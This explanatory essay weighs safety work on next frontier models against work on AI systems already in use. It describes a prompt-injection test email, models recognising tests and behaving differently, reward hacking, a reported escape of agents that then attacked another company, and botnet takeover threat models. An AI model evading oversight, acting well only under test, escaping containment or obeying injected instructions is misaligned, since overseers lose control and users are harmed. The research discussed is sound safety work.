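# Whether AI safety effort should go to the next frontier model or to AI systems already in use

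## The two targets of safety work

AI safety is the field of research and practice that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system acts against its developers' intentions. The field has limited people and money, and those who work in it disagree about where any additional resources should go. Some would devote them to the most capable model about to be built, others to the AI systems that firms, governments and individuals already use.

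A hypothetical insurance broker gives its staff an email assistant. The assistant is ordinary software built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write, answer questions and operate other software. It reads incoming mail, looks up the customer's file and drafts a reply, and it sends routine replies without staff approval. The broker installed the assistant a year ago, and it still runs on what was then the developer's best model. The developer is now training a successor.

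A safety worker at the broker can cut off the assistant's access to files it does not need, have a clerk approve any message that contains bank details, and log everything the assistant does so that someone notices if it starts forwarding mail to a stranger. She can also test the assistant by sending it an email with an instruction hidden in the footer to forward the last ten invoices. If it complies, it is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that gets an AI system to treat text it reads, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction. She can do all of this without access to the inside of the model. Her work helps only the broker, unless she publishes what she found or the assistant's maker changes the product for all its customers.

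Her counterpart at the developer works on the successor model, which no customer has used yet. He can train it to treat the contents of an email as information and never as orders, which would help every product later built on it. He can also test whether it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when nothing suggests it is being tested. While the model is still in training, he can restrict what it can access on the company's network, and he can argue for a later release. None of this would fix the broker's assistant this week, because the assistant does not use the new model.

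### What the installed base contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing or in training at a given time. Models lose this label as more capable ones appear, and the broker's model was a frontier model a year ago. The installed base is all the AI systems in use at a given time, including old and new models, the products built on them, and the data, accounts and tools they can reach. What a system can reach matters a good deal, because a firm that connects a model to its payment system faces a greater risk than one that runs the same model without that connection.

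The two targets overlap because a new frontier model joins the installed base as soon as people start using it. Products in the installed base also differ in whether they ever receive the developer's improvements.

| Kind of product | Where the model runs | What a better model from the developer changes | Who can add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served product that follows the current model, such as a chatbot app | The developer's computers | Users get the new model without doing anything | Mostly the developer |
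| Product pinned to an old version, such as the broker's assistant | The developer's or a cloud company's computers | Nothing, until the product's maker switches or the developer retires the old version | The developer, the product's maker and the customer |
| Downloaded copy of an open-weight model | Wherever the person who downloaded it chooses | Nothing, unless that person replaces the copy | Only whoever runs the copy |

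Firms have decent reasons to pin a version. Someone at the broker has checked that the assistant handles complaints properly, and a new model might handle them differently. But a firm that pins a version goes without whatever safety training the newer model received. The developer keeps some influence over a pinned model, because requests still pass through computers where the developer can filter them.

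A developer loses that influence once it releases an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, and the developer can neither recall nor update the copies. Open-weight models are also one way capabilities spread. The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, and it determines how long everyone else has to prepare.

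### From training to wide use

Most of the dispute's terms can be explained by following a single system through its life, starting with the successor model's training. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, first using huge bodies of text and then using examples and feedback that show the behaviour it wants. Most alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developer and users intend, happens in this second stage. A small part of it is teaching the successor to ignore instructions hidden in emails. This produces a model-level measure, a safeguard built into the model itself, as does training a model to refuse requests for malware. Every copy of the model includes these safeguards, although someone who downloads a copy can often remove them with further training.

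Evaluation usually comes before a model's release and often starts on unfinished versions. It tests what the model can do and how it tends to behave, which are separate questions. A model may be able to break into a server but almost never try, or it may be eager to please in ways that do harm, which takes no special ability.

Internal use means a developer running its own model in training, testing or daily work, well before public release or without one. A model that writes the company's code already has access to valuable systems, so it also needs system-level measures, which are safeguards in the product or organisation around the model, such as limited permissions, logging or human approval.

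After release, product makers connect the model to mailboxes, customer records and payment services, and the number of system-level measures grows. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that watch a user's email and calendar and act without a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot can sign in to websites with the user's permission and pay for purchases, but the user confirms every payment. This confirmation step works the same way however well OpenAI has aligned the underlying model. Dots are on by default in companies' ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, so the broker's assistant is close to a mass product.

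Finally, once an AI system is in wide use, the harm may reach people who never chose an AI product. Downstream defences, such as email filtering, software patching and the screening of DNA orders, act at that point. A good one works whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. These defences contribute to resilience, the capacity of a system or society to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. For the broker, resilience might mean being able to answer customers by telephone for a week with the assistant switched off.

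### Upstream and downstream safety

These measures come from two professional traditions with different ways of thinking. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls them upstream and downstream. McDermid, Jia and Habli all work on safety assurance at the University of York and approach the subject from the downstream side.

Downstream safety is by far the older of the two. It grew out of space flight and military projects around 1950, and its engineers analyze a system in a particular context of use. They start from a hazard, a situation that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. They trace the failures that could lead to it, down to a sticking valve, and change the design until no single failure can cause the hazard. They then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific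 application in a defined environment. If the environment changes, they need a new argument. In a care home, for example, a humanoid robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work.

Upstream safety, which grew rapidly after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, examines what a model can do, largely apart from any application. McDermid and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which defined "critical capability levels" in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These levels are thresholds at which a model may pose heightened risk without further safeguards. Developers test a model against such thresholds, have experts look for weaknesses, refine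 the model and test it again. Testing without a specific application in mind makes sense because a general-purpose model has no single use, and the ability to help with a bioweapon is alarming even before anyone knows who will use the model.

The traditions differ most plainly over failure rates. Safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation or fewer. In the evaluations of 2024 models that McDermid and colleagues reviewed, attackers got past a model's safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts. Despite this gap, the three engineers do not call the result disastrous, because the acceptable rate depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out. They treat autonomy the same way, since a model able to run more copies of itself might use them for something terrible or something harmless.

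Safety engineers have tried assessing a part without knowing where it will be used, which is roughly what model evaluation involves. One engineer advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, and covering every arrangement proved harder than analysing one actual design. This is a single anecdote, but the difficulty is probably greater for a language model, which has far more possible uses than a motor.

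Downstream methods also have problems. They require engineers to understand the design, and nobody can read a model's billions of parameters the way an engineer reads a drawing. People also do most of the analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues call intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. The search for common mode failures does carry over well. In these failures, several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. Two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, so using one to check the other adds less safety than it seems to. The broader term is correlated failure, which covers systems that tend to fail on the same occasions, often because they share a model, data or supplier. For example, if a thousand brokers run assistants on one model, a single well-crafted attack email may work on all the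 assistants.

McDermid and colleagues conclude that upstream safety contributes to downstream safety but is also a field in its own right. They want upstream testing to identify classes of deviation, general ways in which a model departs from what people intended, which engineers could interpret for a particular setting such as a ship or a hospital. They present this as research still to be done.

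Upstream and downstream work correspond only loosely to the frontier and the installed base. Testing a two-year-old open-weight model for dangerous knowledge is upstream work on the installed base, and designing approval steps for a developer's in-house agents is downstream work at the frontier. Some of the installed base, such as a car's pedestrian detector built on a conventional neural network, does not derive from any frontier model, and better language models do not improve it. "Downstream safety" is also different from a downstream defence. The York engineers use the term to mean the analysis of an AI product in its setting, which leads mainly to system-level measures. A downstream defence such as a spam filter protects people from products that no such engineer has examined.

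### How large the installed base is

ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's own count in December 2026, reported by Mediasat. Estimates of AI use among firms depend heavily on the question asked. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 19 October to 1 November 2026, 24.2% of employers said they had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Another 13.9% did not know, up from 9.6% in the previous survey. The bureau had just changed the wording from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", which may or may not have caused the increase.

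The figures are higher elsewhere. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of Finnish enterprises used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Firm size accounts for some of the spread. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged six Census surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

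All of these figures measure how widely firms use AI, and are a poor guide to how much damage a failure could do. The Census question counts a firm that uses AI for a sales forecast the same as one that gives an AI agent full access to a mailbox. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners, 86% of those who use AI use standalone chatbots, 54% use AI features inside software they already had, and 18% use agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*. The respondents had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are not typical and are, if anything, likely to be ahead of other small firms in using AI. This suggests that only a minority of small firms so far use agents like the broker's assistant.

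### The question at the margin

The dispute is about marginal effort, meaning where the next unit of money or labour should go. Almost nobody says that either target deserves none. Suppose a foundation can pay for one more team of five. It might believe that frontier models carry most of the danger and still assign the team to systems in use, because so many people already work on frontier models that five more would change little. Or it might believe that most harm comes from systems in use and still send the team to a developer to work on its next model, because firms will pay to secure the systems they use.

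Let F(x) be the expected harm that x teams prevent by working on frontier models, and I(y) the expected harm that y teams prevent by working on systems already in use. The next team should work on frontier models if F(x + 1) − F(x) is larger than I(y + 1) − I(y). This comparison depends on how many teams already work on each target, not on whether F(x) or I(y) is larger. It also depends on one's general view of AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as "normal technology", a tool whose effects depend on gradual adoption and which people can keep under control. Someone who accepts this view will put a lower value on F(x + 1) − F(x) than someone who expects a sudden loss of control.

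Some of the benefit of work on either target goes to the other, although the formula treats the two as separate. Training the next model to resist prompt injection protects the broker once it upgrades, and the attacks that the broker logs can become test cases for the developer. People disagree about how large this shared benefit is and how soon it arrives. Effort also can't be moved between the targets as easily as money. A researcher needs the developer to grant access to an unreleased model, while the broker decides whether a clerk must read the message before it goes out.

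## The case for working on the most capable next model

People who would assign the next safety team to a frontier model developer usually rely on some mix of five arguments. A reader can accept one and reject another, and the arguments do not all support the same kind of work.

Much of the reasoning is several years old. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) criticised a pattern he often saw in policy proposals, in which a company builds an AI system, somebody tests it, and the system is then either released or sent back for more work. That approach suits cars, because a faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road. Korzekwa thought it failed for advanced AI because nobody could yet test a finished system reliably, and because an unsafe system could do substantial harm before its release.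 He accepted that product-style rules might still be useful alongside other measures, especially early on. He was writing about regulation, but both reasons also bear on where a funder should put a team.

### Dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier

The simplest argument is that the newest models can do dangerous things that older ones cannot. Whoever studies the newest model therefore learns of a danger first, and can restrict the model or warn others before the ability spreads. Governments accepted the premise in 2023, when they stated in the Bletchley Declaration, issued after the first AI Safety Summit, that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to risks of this kind because they judged that scientific understanding is weakest there.

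The best example for advocates of working on the next model is from 2025, when several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) gives a more recent example from cybersecurity, where new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. Someone who studied only the models already in use during those years would have been behind the latest capabilities the whole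 time.

However, the best place to defend against a danger may not be where it first appears. Those newly found vulnerabilities are in software that other people run and other people have to patch. Some new abilities also arrive without a new model. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training and from letting a model use more computing power while it answers. A product maker can apply some of these techniques to a model that has already been released. A model that passed its tests in the spring may therefore be able to do more by the autumn, in a product that the developer's testers never saw.

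Defenders of frontier work can reply that even a small team is useful there, because a few testers can warn a great many people who patch systems. That seems right, but it supports evaluating the frontier model much more than it supports doing alignment research on it.

### Some failures may need a capable model

A case for alignment research also needs the premise that some failures do not exist in weaker models, so nobody can study them there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI development made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so working on their alignment risks was like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models an "almost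 endless gold mine of insight". With an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, he argues, alignment researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time, including more testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

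The failure cited most often here is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results reveal little about how it will behave in use. Korzekwa illustrated the danger with an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria had the system measure each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and delete any mutant that had sped up. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's unchanging inputs and stop copying when they received them.

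This story poses a problem for the argument it illustrates. Ofria's organisms were tiny programs with no understanding of anything. Selection alone produced their good behaviour under test, so that pattern does not require a capable model. But a model might need to be capable to work out from its general knowledge that it is being watched and decide to behave well.

Evaluation awareness is now a practical problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

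### How well models recognise tests

The broadest recent measurement uses models far smaller than that one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. It gave each model 500 chat conversations and asked whether each one came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

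Of the 37 models, 24 did better than guessing. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, while people scored 0.819 in earlier work on the same kind of material. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing, which fits the idea that the ability requires a minimum level of capability. But ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07 to the score. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. If the size trend continued, which is not guaranteed, a model would need roughly thirty times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B to match people.

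Part of the apparent awareness also came from models recognising the style of benchmark questions. To control for this, Nayan and colleagues ran a second experiment with 5,733 prompts, in which some test prompts read like casual chat and some real requests read like benchmark questions. The best score fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, so it had mostly been recognising the style.

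None of this matters for safety unless the models also act on it. To measure that, the researchers defined a safety validity gap:

SVG(S, c₁, c₂) = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|

Here S measures safe behaviour, such as how often a model refuses, and c₁ and c₂ are contexts that present the same task but differ in how much they resemble a test. One 8-billion-parameter model refused outright 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical, a gap of 5.8 percentage points. Ambiguous answers replaced most of the lost refusals, and the rate of full compliance hardly changed.

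The researchers then put 200 harmful requests to 35 models under several framings. With no special framing, the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the answer. The models were sensitive to context, but the similar size of the two drops does not fit a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being graded. The result also depends on how the answers are scored. When another language model judged them, 21 of 140 framing effects were statistically significant, compared with one when the researchers searched for keywords.

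Researchers disagree about whether larger models are steadily more aware that they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that awareness grows with a fixed power of model size across four model families, so one could forecast it for models not yet built. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied more sizes within each family, 11 models in all, and found no such simple law. Within a family, awareness sometimes rose and then fell with size, or did the reverse.

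Manek also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes picked up the difference between tests and real use more strongly than the models' answers did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes found this distinction in all six models it covered. A model can evidently carry the information without acting on it, so watching its answers may not be enough. Anyone can run a probe on a downloaded model, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can run one on a frontier model hosted on the developer's computers.

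These measurements support a weaker claim than Amodei's. Evaluation awareness is faint in the smallest models and clearer in larger, more heavily trained ones, but a university can study much of it on models that anyone can download. Nobody has shown that these small models have the strategic version that worries people most, and the studies cannot establish whether it requires a frontier model. A reasonable funder might have researchers develop methods on open-weight models and use scarce frontier access to check whether the methods still work there, which would take less frontier work than the comparison with bacteria suggests.

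### Testing a model apart from its product

Even a test that a model cannot recognise leaves out most of what surrounds the model in use, such as the broker's mailbox and customer files. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Korzekwa's claim that nobody can reliably test a finished AI system also weakens his own side's case. If it is true, the developer's testers produce weak evidence too, and a funder might prefer to pay people to watch what systems do in use.

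One decent reply is that frontier work can include more than testing finished models. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can assess training methods and internal processes as well as finished models. Another is that products built on the model have the same problem. A model that can tell a test from real use may also recognise the safety worker's test email, with its instruction hidden in the footer. The broker could still learn from the assistant's real behaviour, but only after exposing real customers to it.

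These replies seem strong when a model conceals its misbehaviour, because the evidence is inside the model or in how its developer trained it. They are weak for an ordinary leak of customer files, where the assistant's permissions matter most and the model's developer has never seen them.

### Harm can start before there is a product

Korzekwa argues that "public risk from AI begins during development, not at the time of deployment", so some harm can happen before there is a product to make safer. He reasons that training a system to do well on real tasks tends to make it plan toward goals and use information about the wider world. Systems have already found solutions that nobody intended. One game-playing program discovered a bug and collected nearly a million points without advancing to the next level. A more capable system might exploit bugs in the computers it runs on, or persuade a member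 of staff to help it escape. Escaping might not take great intelligence. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread by copying itself between machines, hit an estimated 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours.

In 2023 this was mostly a prediction. It became much more concrete in July 2026, when, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, more than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a testing environment and hundreds of them attacked another company, Hugging Face. No safety worker at a firm like the broker could have prevented that, because the agents were not part of anything her firm had bought.

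Internal use carries a second kind of risk, because developers now use their models to build and supervise other models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify that oversight. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 call for companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. He also suggests that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He says Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

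A critic can accept all of this and still deny that it favours alignment research. Restricting what agents can reach, separating their network from the internet and reading their logs are system-level measures, the same kind of work the safety worker does at the broker. In that case the developer is another firm with AI systems to secure. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give the critic some support, because they judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

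Korzekwa would answer that containment gets harder as models improve, since a system that does something dangerous and unintended has a strong incentive to avoid detection. Both views can be right at different times. As long as incidents come from neglected precautions, a security engineer at the developer will probably prevent more harm than an alignment researcher. Once a model can get past good precautions, security also depends on the model itself being trustworthy.

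### A fix at the source reaches later products

Every product built on a model inherits the model's behavior, so one improvement in training can replace thousands of separate repairs. This argument from leverage holds even if frontier models are not especially dangerous. Suppose 100,000 firms run assistants like the broker's, 30% of them move to the successor model, and better training removes a tenth of the expected harm at each of those. The developer's team has then prevented as much harm as if it had made 3,000 firms perfectly safe, which is far more firms than a team could reach by visiting them one at a time.

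Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a fix can also reach products built on other companies' models, because those companies can adopt technical safety methods once a developer publishes them and come under pressure to match its responsible practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, so his account deserves some caution, though the mechanism is plausible.

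All three numbers in the example could be much smaller. Products pinned to earlier models, and downloaded copies of those models, do not receive the fix. The fix may also remove less harm than its designers hope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that attacks on safeguards have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Leverage applies equally to mistakes, because a flaw in training also reaches every later product. Work on systems already in use can have leverage too. A team that improves a widely used email filter, or the default permissions in popular assistant software, protects thousands of firms at once.

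Another objection is that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and being ahead also speeds up the field. Amodei accepts both points, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the influence isn't worth the acceleration. He says that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too, and that the safety standard it pulls them toward is still "woefully inadequate". He also cites Amodei's admission that a company can exert some of this pull without being in the lead. The objection applies most strongly to money that helps a developer get ahead, and less to a team that develops a training method and publishes it for everyone.

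Some advocates of working on the next frontier model have a financial interest in that work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf mainly argues against industry self-regulation, but his point applies to any argument that would direct safety money and authority toward frontier companies. It is a reason to want evidence from people without such a stake, but it does not refute the arguments, some of which Korzekwa made in 2023 from a research group that did not sell models.

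### An escape may leave no second chance

The last argument is that some AI failures would not allow developers to learn from accidents, as makers of ordinary products can. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If that happened with a sufficiently capable system, nobody could go back and fix the training, so developers would have to fix that model beforehand.

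Korzekwa argued that limiting access would not be enough protection. A product-safety approach gives an AI system influence only after someone has verified that it is safe, but the fear about advanced AI is that it would seek influence nobody gave it, which could happen before or after release. He also warned against waiting for clear signs of danger, because systems might learn, with relatively little warning, to seek power and hide what they were doing.

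Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents as badly aligned as those of July but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He estimates that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The world could probably recover from such a disaster, but 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, thinks loss of control could perhaps lead to permanent human disempowerment.

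Some evidence points the other way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues concluded that then-current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks, although the systems were improving in relevant areas. Their assessment drew on material published before December 2025, so it does not cover the agents of July 2026 or later models. The July agents caused no major damage, which supports a more hopeful reading. If failures grow gradually, people have a chance to correct course after each one. This assumes that no single step is too large, and Amodei's timetable allows very few steps.

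A harder problem for the argument is that it establishes only how much is at stake. Let L be the loss if a model escapes for good, and Δp the amount by which one more team lowers the probability of that. The team's value is then

Δp × L

If the potential loss L is enormous, even a tiny reduction in its probability, Δp, is worthwhile. But the work has to reduce the probability at least slightly, and nobody has a good way to measure Δp. Work on systems already in use can also lower the probability. For example, patching servers leaves fewer vulnerable computers for a botnet to take over. High stakes therefore raise the value of both kinds of work, and they favour the frontier only if a team lowers the probability by more there than it would by working on existing systems.

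Some people accept that there may be no second chance and conclude that nobody should build the model. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, is quoted in Common Dreams calling for a prohibition on "AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects this because he believes that stopping is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build such systems first, and that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Where to put a team of five depends largely on whether stopping is in fact infeasible. If companies will train the next model whatever the team does, helping to make it safer is one of the few options left at the frontier. If governments could realistically prevent it, the team might do more good by helping them work out how to enforce a ban.

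## The normal-technology case for defences beyond the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton University researchers who see AI as normal technology, think most of the protection has to come from outside the model, through system-level measures and downstream defences. A team that helps make the next model safer and a team that helps governments ban it both concentrate on the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued their case in several essays since 2024, and in September 2026 they admitted that part of it had been wrong.

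### What a model can know about a request

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model, and that the model usually lacks this information. They therefore reject the assumption, held by many people in AI, that examining an AI system's model can establish whether the system is safe.

Suppose a criminal wants to get into the insurance broker's network by phishing, which means tricking someone into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. He asks a model for a friendly but urgent email that reminds a clerk of a project deadline and asks her to open the attached schedule. An office manager might make the same request. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, "phishing emails are just regular emails". A model could reliably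 refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including honest marketing.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes a phishing campaign in which the attacker scans social media for personal details, picks targets, writes a tailored message to each and then exploits the accounts whose passwords he has collected. The essay argues that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, only their combination, and that they are combined only in the attacker's own software. A developer could help the model judge users' intentions by giving it more information about them, such as their search history. But this would break the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and it would give data thieves a new target.

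The 2024 essay gives two more examples. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so a model could be guaranteed never to help only if it refused all bioengineering requests. A propagandist doesn't need false statements, so even a perfectly truthful model could supply the material. Research found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

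The biology example is out of date in one respect. In 2024 the two authors stressed that the information was already on the internet, but by 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help a novice build a biological weapon. This makes it more dangerous to let a harmful request through, but harmful requests that look harmless are no easier to recognise.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. They still want people to attack new models in tests, so that defenders have early warning if, for example, a model can run a complete hacking campaign. They would prefer outsiders to lead these tests, because a developer that builds the most powerful attack it can may find a danger it cannot fix, and then have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. On this point they are close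 to advocates of frontier work who want a few testers to warn everyone else.

### When the wording gives the purpose away

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes the newsletter Jural Networks, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with much of the essay but objects to the general rule. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

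Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed some exceptions themselves. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, because that content is harmful however it is used, and they treat memorised copyrighted text similarly. They first listed intimate images of non-consenting people as well, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented. They still think that refusing all nude images is worthwhile, while refusing all emails would be hard to justify. They therefore concede that a model's inability to tell good requests from bad does not settle whether to train it to refuse. That decision also depends on how much people lose when the model refuses.

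Some requests also reveal a good deal about the person making them. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that a user is malicious, given the wording = odds beforehand × (how often malicious users choose that wording ÷ how often other users do)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 people who ask for a persuasive email is a phisher. If phishers and marketers word their requests identically, as in the case Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the wording carries no information. But suppose a user asks for an email that poses as the recipient's bank and collects card numbers, a request that phishers make 500 times as often as other people do. The odds that the user is a phisher rise from 1:999 to 500:999, or about one chance in three. The other people who make this request might be writing material for staff training. The phishing argument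 therefore depends on a request with nothing suspicious in it.

"AI as Normal Technology" includes a suspicious request in its own example of a campaign. A model that an attacker asks to exploit other people's accounts with harvested passwords has most of the context it needs to recognise the request as malicious.

A careful criminal would ask for a phishing email without naming the bank, then add the name afterwards. Refusals therefore mostly stop careless attackers, and the 2025 essay grants that alignment can slow down casual ones. Refusals are more useful when the attacker cannot leave out the revealing part of his request and still get the help he needs. Someone who cannot write malware has to ask for it, so a refusal hinders him more, at least until he finds a downloaded model that complies.

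Agents also change the argument somewhat. In 2024 the typical model answered one request at a time. An agent that carries out a whole campaign handles all the steps, unless the attacker divides the work among several accounts. The developer can look for such campaigns too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reviewing hundreds of requests from one account afterwards is much easier than judging each as it arrives. The developer operates this safeguard outside the model, and it does not exist for downloaded copies. So even if the model is the wrong place to stop misuse, a team at a developer could still be well placed to stop it.

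### Three stages between a model and its effects

The argument about requests applies at any speed of progress, and *AI as Normal Technology* adds an argument about time. It distinguishes between invention (developing new methods such as large language models), innovation (building products with them), and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates these with a language model, a code editor built on it, and individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. Diffusion then continues as people adapt what they do to the new tool.

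Different things slow each stage. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let an unreliable car learn on the roads the way a chess program can learn by playing itself for a few hours. Diffusion is often slower still. Factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

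Safety is one reason for the delay. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to remain slow to hand over important decisions to AI, partly because of failures like this and partly because regulators insist on it.

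If they are right, there is time to find and correct many faults while the system is in use but before much depends on it, and the speed at which models improve matters less. This supports spending on products and institutions, although a slow process also gives alignment researchers more time.

The argument from slow diffusion does not cover attackers. The writer Derek Thompson accepted the two authors' view of jobs but not their view of risk, and they treated these questions separately in their reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026. They base their labour-market forecast on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They say an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

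Readers of the 2025 essay could easily have missed this, because the essay says that both benefits and risks arise mainly in deployment. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still spoke of bottlenecks that delay AI's impacts, "both good and bad". That seems right for harm to workers or institutions, but wrong for harm done by a criminal with a new hacking tool.

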